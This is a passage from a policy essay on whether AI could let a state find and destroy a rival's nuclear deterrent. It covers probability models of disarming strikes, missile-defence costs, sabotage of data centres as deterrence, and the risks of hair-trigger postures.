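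North Korea shows that a poor country can make its missiles harder to find and destroy without advanced AI. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) estimates that it has over 200 launchers for shorter-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. In February 2026 its state media showed 50 new launchers that factories had reportedly built in two months, according to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026). A CSIS study of one base for intercontinental missiles predicts that its launchers would leave in a crisis and fire from sites the army has already surveyed. According to Heritage Foundation's *North Korea*, solid-fuel missiles are harder for satellites to spot because they need no fuel lorries and spend less time in the open.

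Silos don't move, so AI is less useful for finding them. A state can avoid losing the missiles inside by launching them before the attacker's warheads arrive, but this policy, called launch on warning, leaves very little time to recognise a false alarm. Pimpale points out that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

### Cutting communications and intercepting missiles

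An attacker might not need to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. The American system for warning leaders and relaying their orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. AI cannot change that, so Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible danger. A cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to find and destroy the remaining weapons.

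The attacker could not be sure that its cyberattack would work, because testing it on the real network might look like the start of a war. The victim may also have arranged to retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, to be opened if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders if its leaders were dead, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in use. Fearon adds that a state worried about AI hackers could isolate its command systems more thoroughly from other networks and send orders using printed random codes.

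Missile defences must intercept warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour. AI could predict their paths, speed up decisions and help tell real warheads from decoys. But decoys are cheap, and rivals can manipulate their own missile tests so that the attacker's AI is trained on misleading data. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not Russia's.

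Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could reportedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon expects better missile defences to encourage other countries to develop similar alternatives.

### The odds of a perfect attack

Suppose a state has 110 hidden submarines, launchers and other weapons platforms, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 0.4% chance of destroying them all, and on average between five and six survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

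Even a missile defence with a low failure rate can leave an attacker exposed to retaliation. If a state has 300 warheads, and each has only a 0.5% chance of surviving the first strike and getting through the defences, there is about a 78% chance that at least one will land.

But an attacker that improves both its first strike and its missile defences can greatly raise its odds. The table assumes that each of the 110 platforms carries four warheads and that all the chances are independent.

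| Chance of destroying each platform | Chance of intercepting each remaining warhead | Chance that no warhead lands |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 90% | 15% |
| 99% | 0% | 33% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Even in the last row, the attacker has an 18% chance of losing at least one city if the warheads are aimed at cities. Few governments would choose a war on those terms. But raising the chance of losing no city from 0.4% to 82% would greatly change the balance between the two countries, and the attacker would not need to be perfect at either task to achieve it.

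In reality, the errors would probably be correlated. One new sensor might expose every submarine of a certain type, or one decoy might fool the attacker's whole system. In an extreme case, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding all 110 platforms and a 5% chance of finding none and facing the whole arsenal. It still finds 95% of the platforms on average, but its chance of finding them all rises from 0.4% to 95%.

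Correlation has a similar effect on the 300 warheads. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker's plan has a hidden flaw that gives each warhead a 5% chance of landing, and that otherwise none can land. The average chance per warhead is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one lands falls from 78% to about 10%. If the plan has the flaw, about 15 warheads land on average.

The small chance of success in the independent case therefore does not prove that a deterrent is safe. A state can reduce the danger by deploying several kinds of weapons that require different sensors to find. The attacker cannot rehearse the attack on the real targets, so it has no good way to learn whether its system has a hidden flaw. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success for an untried plan with thousands of uncertain steps.

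### Pimpale's argument about cost

Pimpale argues that expense, rather than physics, has prevented disarming attacks. The cost-exchange ratio compares what a state pays to add a weapon with what its rival pays to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the state building interceptors spends ten times as much as its rival. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, that state would spend a tenth as much as its rival.

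Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. That would lower the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, which would only make the two sides' costs equal, while the reversal in the example requires a hundredfold cut.

Even a tenfold cut in costs is ambitious. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending AI might replace. Research and development takes 28–48% of it, and administration and sales take 21–22%. If AI did all this work for free, the companies' costs would fall only two- or threefold, because production takes the other 31–51%. But Pimpale argues that many parts are expensive because their prices also cover research, development and overhead. A device that helps a satellite work out which way it is facing can cost over $100,000,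 though its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

Space-based interceptors orbit the Earth, so most are out of range when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that takes very powerful AI seriously, says the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably. At $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. Unless each missile cost more than that, North Korea could launch many at once from the same area and overwhelm the system for less than the United States would spend to expand it.

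The cost argument is stronger for sensors. A satellite network that can find 100 launchers can often find 200 at little extra cost, while the state that owns the launchers has to pay for each new one. Its best response is probably to build cheap decoys, as long as the attacker's AI cannot learn to recognise them.

Pimpale describes three options for a state that is falling behind. It can expand its arsenal, but this may become unaffordable if the AI leader can neutralise each new weapon more cheaply. It can try to slow the leader's AI by disrupting chip supplies or sabotaging the training of new models. It can also seek a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, though the leader would have little reason to sign one that mainly helped its rival. Prospects for arms control were poor in 2026 even between established nuclear powers. New START,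 the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February, and *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) criticises the Trump administration for not engaging constructively with Russia or China on a replacement.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should discourage it from trying. The rivals could begin with spying and secret interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

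Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. A state could therefore sabotage a rival's data centres to protect a nuclear deterrent that it might not be able to defend later.

The weaker state has to threaten sabotage early because, as Pimpale points out, once the AI lead is large enough, the leading state will already have trained the systems that matter. The weaker state must also be able to tell a dangerous AI project from an ordinary one and damage it badly enough to make a difference. A closed regime whose hackers have fallen behind might be unable to do either. Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent, especially if the leading state mistook it for the opening of a larger attack.

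*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI could give a country a decisive military advantage only if it caused a very rapid leap in military power and undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could catch up or interfere. But if rival governments expected such a leap, they would have a strong reason to attack the AI project before it was finished, as American officials considered doing to China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. The paper therefore recommends an agreement, with inspections, not to build AI that greatly exceeds human abilities.

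### Coercion without disarmament

An AI leader might gain influence over a nuclear-armed regime without being able to disarm it. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academic strategists think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long been based on the assumption that the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty is important, and that a country able to limit the damage can make more credible threats.

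The S/N model used earlier for Schelling's argument shows how this might work. If a state leading in AI would lose a hundredth as much by backing down (S) as it would in a nuclear war (N), it backs down once the risk of war passes 1%. If better weapons and defences cut its expected losses in a war by 90%, it can hold out until the risk reaches 10%.

Improved defences would help an AI leader most in disputes that do not threaten the weaker regime's survival, and could let it win many of them. Suppose a trade concession would harm the regime 5% as much as a nuclear war would. Without the improved defences, the regime could outlast the leader, but with them the regime would give way first. Rulers told to give up power could still accept a much greater risk of war than the leader could, so the leader could not safely overthrow them.

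A state that leads in AI but doubts it could disarm its rival could use its advantage gradually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the leader combines a series of limited demands with propaganda and deniable attacks on industry, none of which quite justifies a nuclear response. This is dangerous because nobody knows in advance which demand the weaker government will refuse.

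There are also reasons to expect a state with a large AI lead to show restraint. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI had found all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it and be certain enough to attack. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to strike the Soviet Union. By Winter-Levy's figures, the combined economy of South Korea and the United States is about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the two countries still cannot make North Korea do much that it strongly opposes. Unlike the shogunate that Perry threatened in 1853, North Korea can retaliate.

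Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect the effects of an AI lead to appear abroad if deterrence survives. A country with AGI could help its allies win wars against a nuclear rival's allies, because the rival would not risk its own destruction over a distant conflict. The rival regime could then lose most of its foreign influence while remaining safe at home.

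### Riskier ways to keep a deterrent

A state that doubts its arsenal would survive an attack may prepare to use it sooner. Goldstein and Salib think such a state might give more officers the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly stops it. Winter-Levy mentions smaller changes, such as driving mobile launchers faster or sending them fewer signals. Each would make an attack harder to plan but an accident more likely.

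*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, predicts that confident states will be more cautious about using AI in their nuclear systems. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate. If they trusted an unreliable warning system, they might launch in response to a false alarm.

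In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Brundage warns that a government may feel it has to strike first if it believes its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. That belief could start a war even if it is wrong, and before anyone has built the weapons the government fears.

Lieber and Press point out that leaders losing a conventional war may use a nuclear weapon to try to force a ceasefire. They think better American weapons could discourage this by making surrender with a safe exile look more attractive. But the same weapons could convince the leaders that they must use their arsenal before they lose it.

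### How fast each side can adapt

The most important disagreement is about time. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into military advantage with how fast a threatened state can respond. Suppose the AI leader needs one year to build a better tracking system, and its rival needs two years to build enough new launchers and decoys to defeat it. If both start at the same time, the rival is exposed for one year. If the rival starts only when the tracking system is ready, it is exposed for two years. If the rival needs only nine months and starts when the leader does, it is never exposed.

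A rival could see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and would have time to respond, but it might not know that the leading state's AI had suddenly become better at interpreting data the state already collected. Better software could therefore open a more dangerous gap than a huge construction programme, although the leading state's military would still need time to test the system, change its plans and persuade politicians to trust it.

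Researchers disagree about whether faster progress would make this period more dangerous. In the collection on the AGI race, Kreps argues that prolonged uncertainty about what rivals can do makes mistakes more likely, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages governments and companies to cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which countries trying to hide or find nuclear weapons are unlikely to offer.

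*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that the outcome would depend heavily on the target. It argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little advanced AI, so it might have trouble keeping up unless China helped. Smaller nuclear states would be the most exposed. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 platforms, it would have a 36% chance of destroying them all, compared with 0.4% if there were 110.

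According to that essay, a nuclear arsenal only gives a state time, which is of little use if the state cannot develop or obtain advanced AI. Simple countermeasures may be more effective than this implies. North Korea can add launchers, decoys and tunnels without matching American AI, and each one makes a disarming attack less certain to succeed. But an AI leader that could invent a new way of finding launchers every few months might make those measures obsolete faster than North Korea could dig tunnels.
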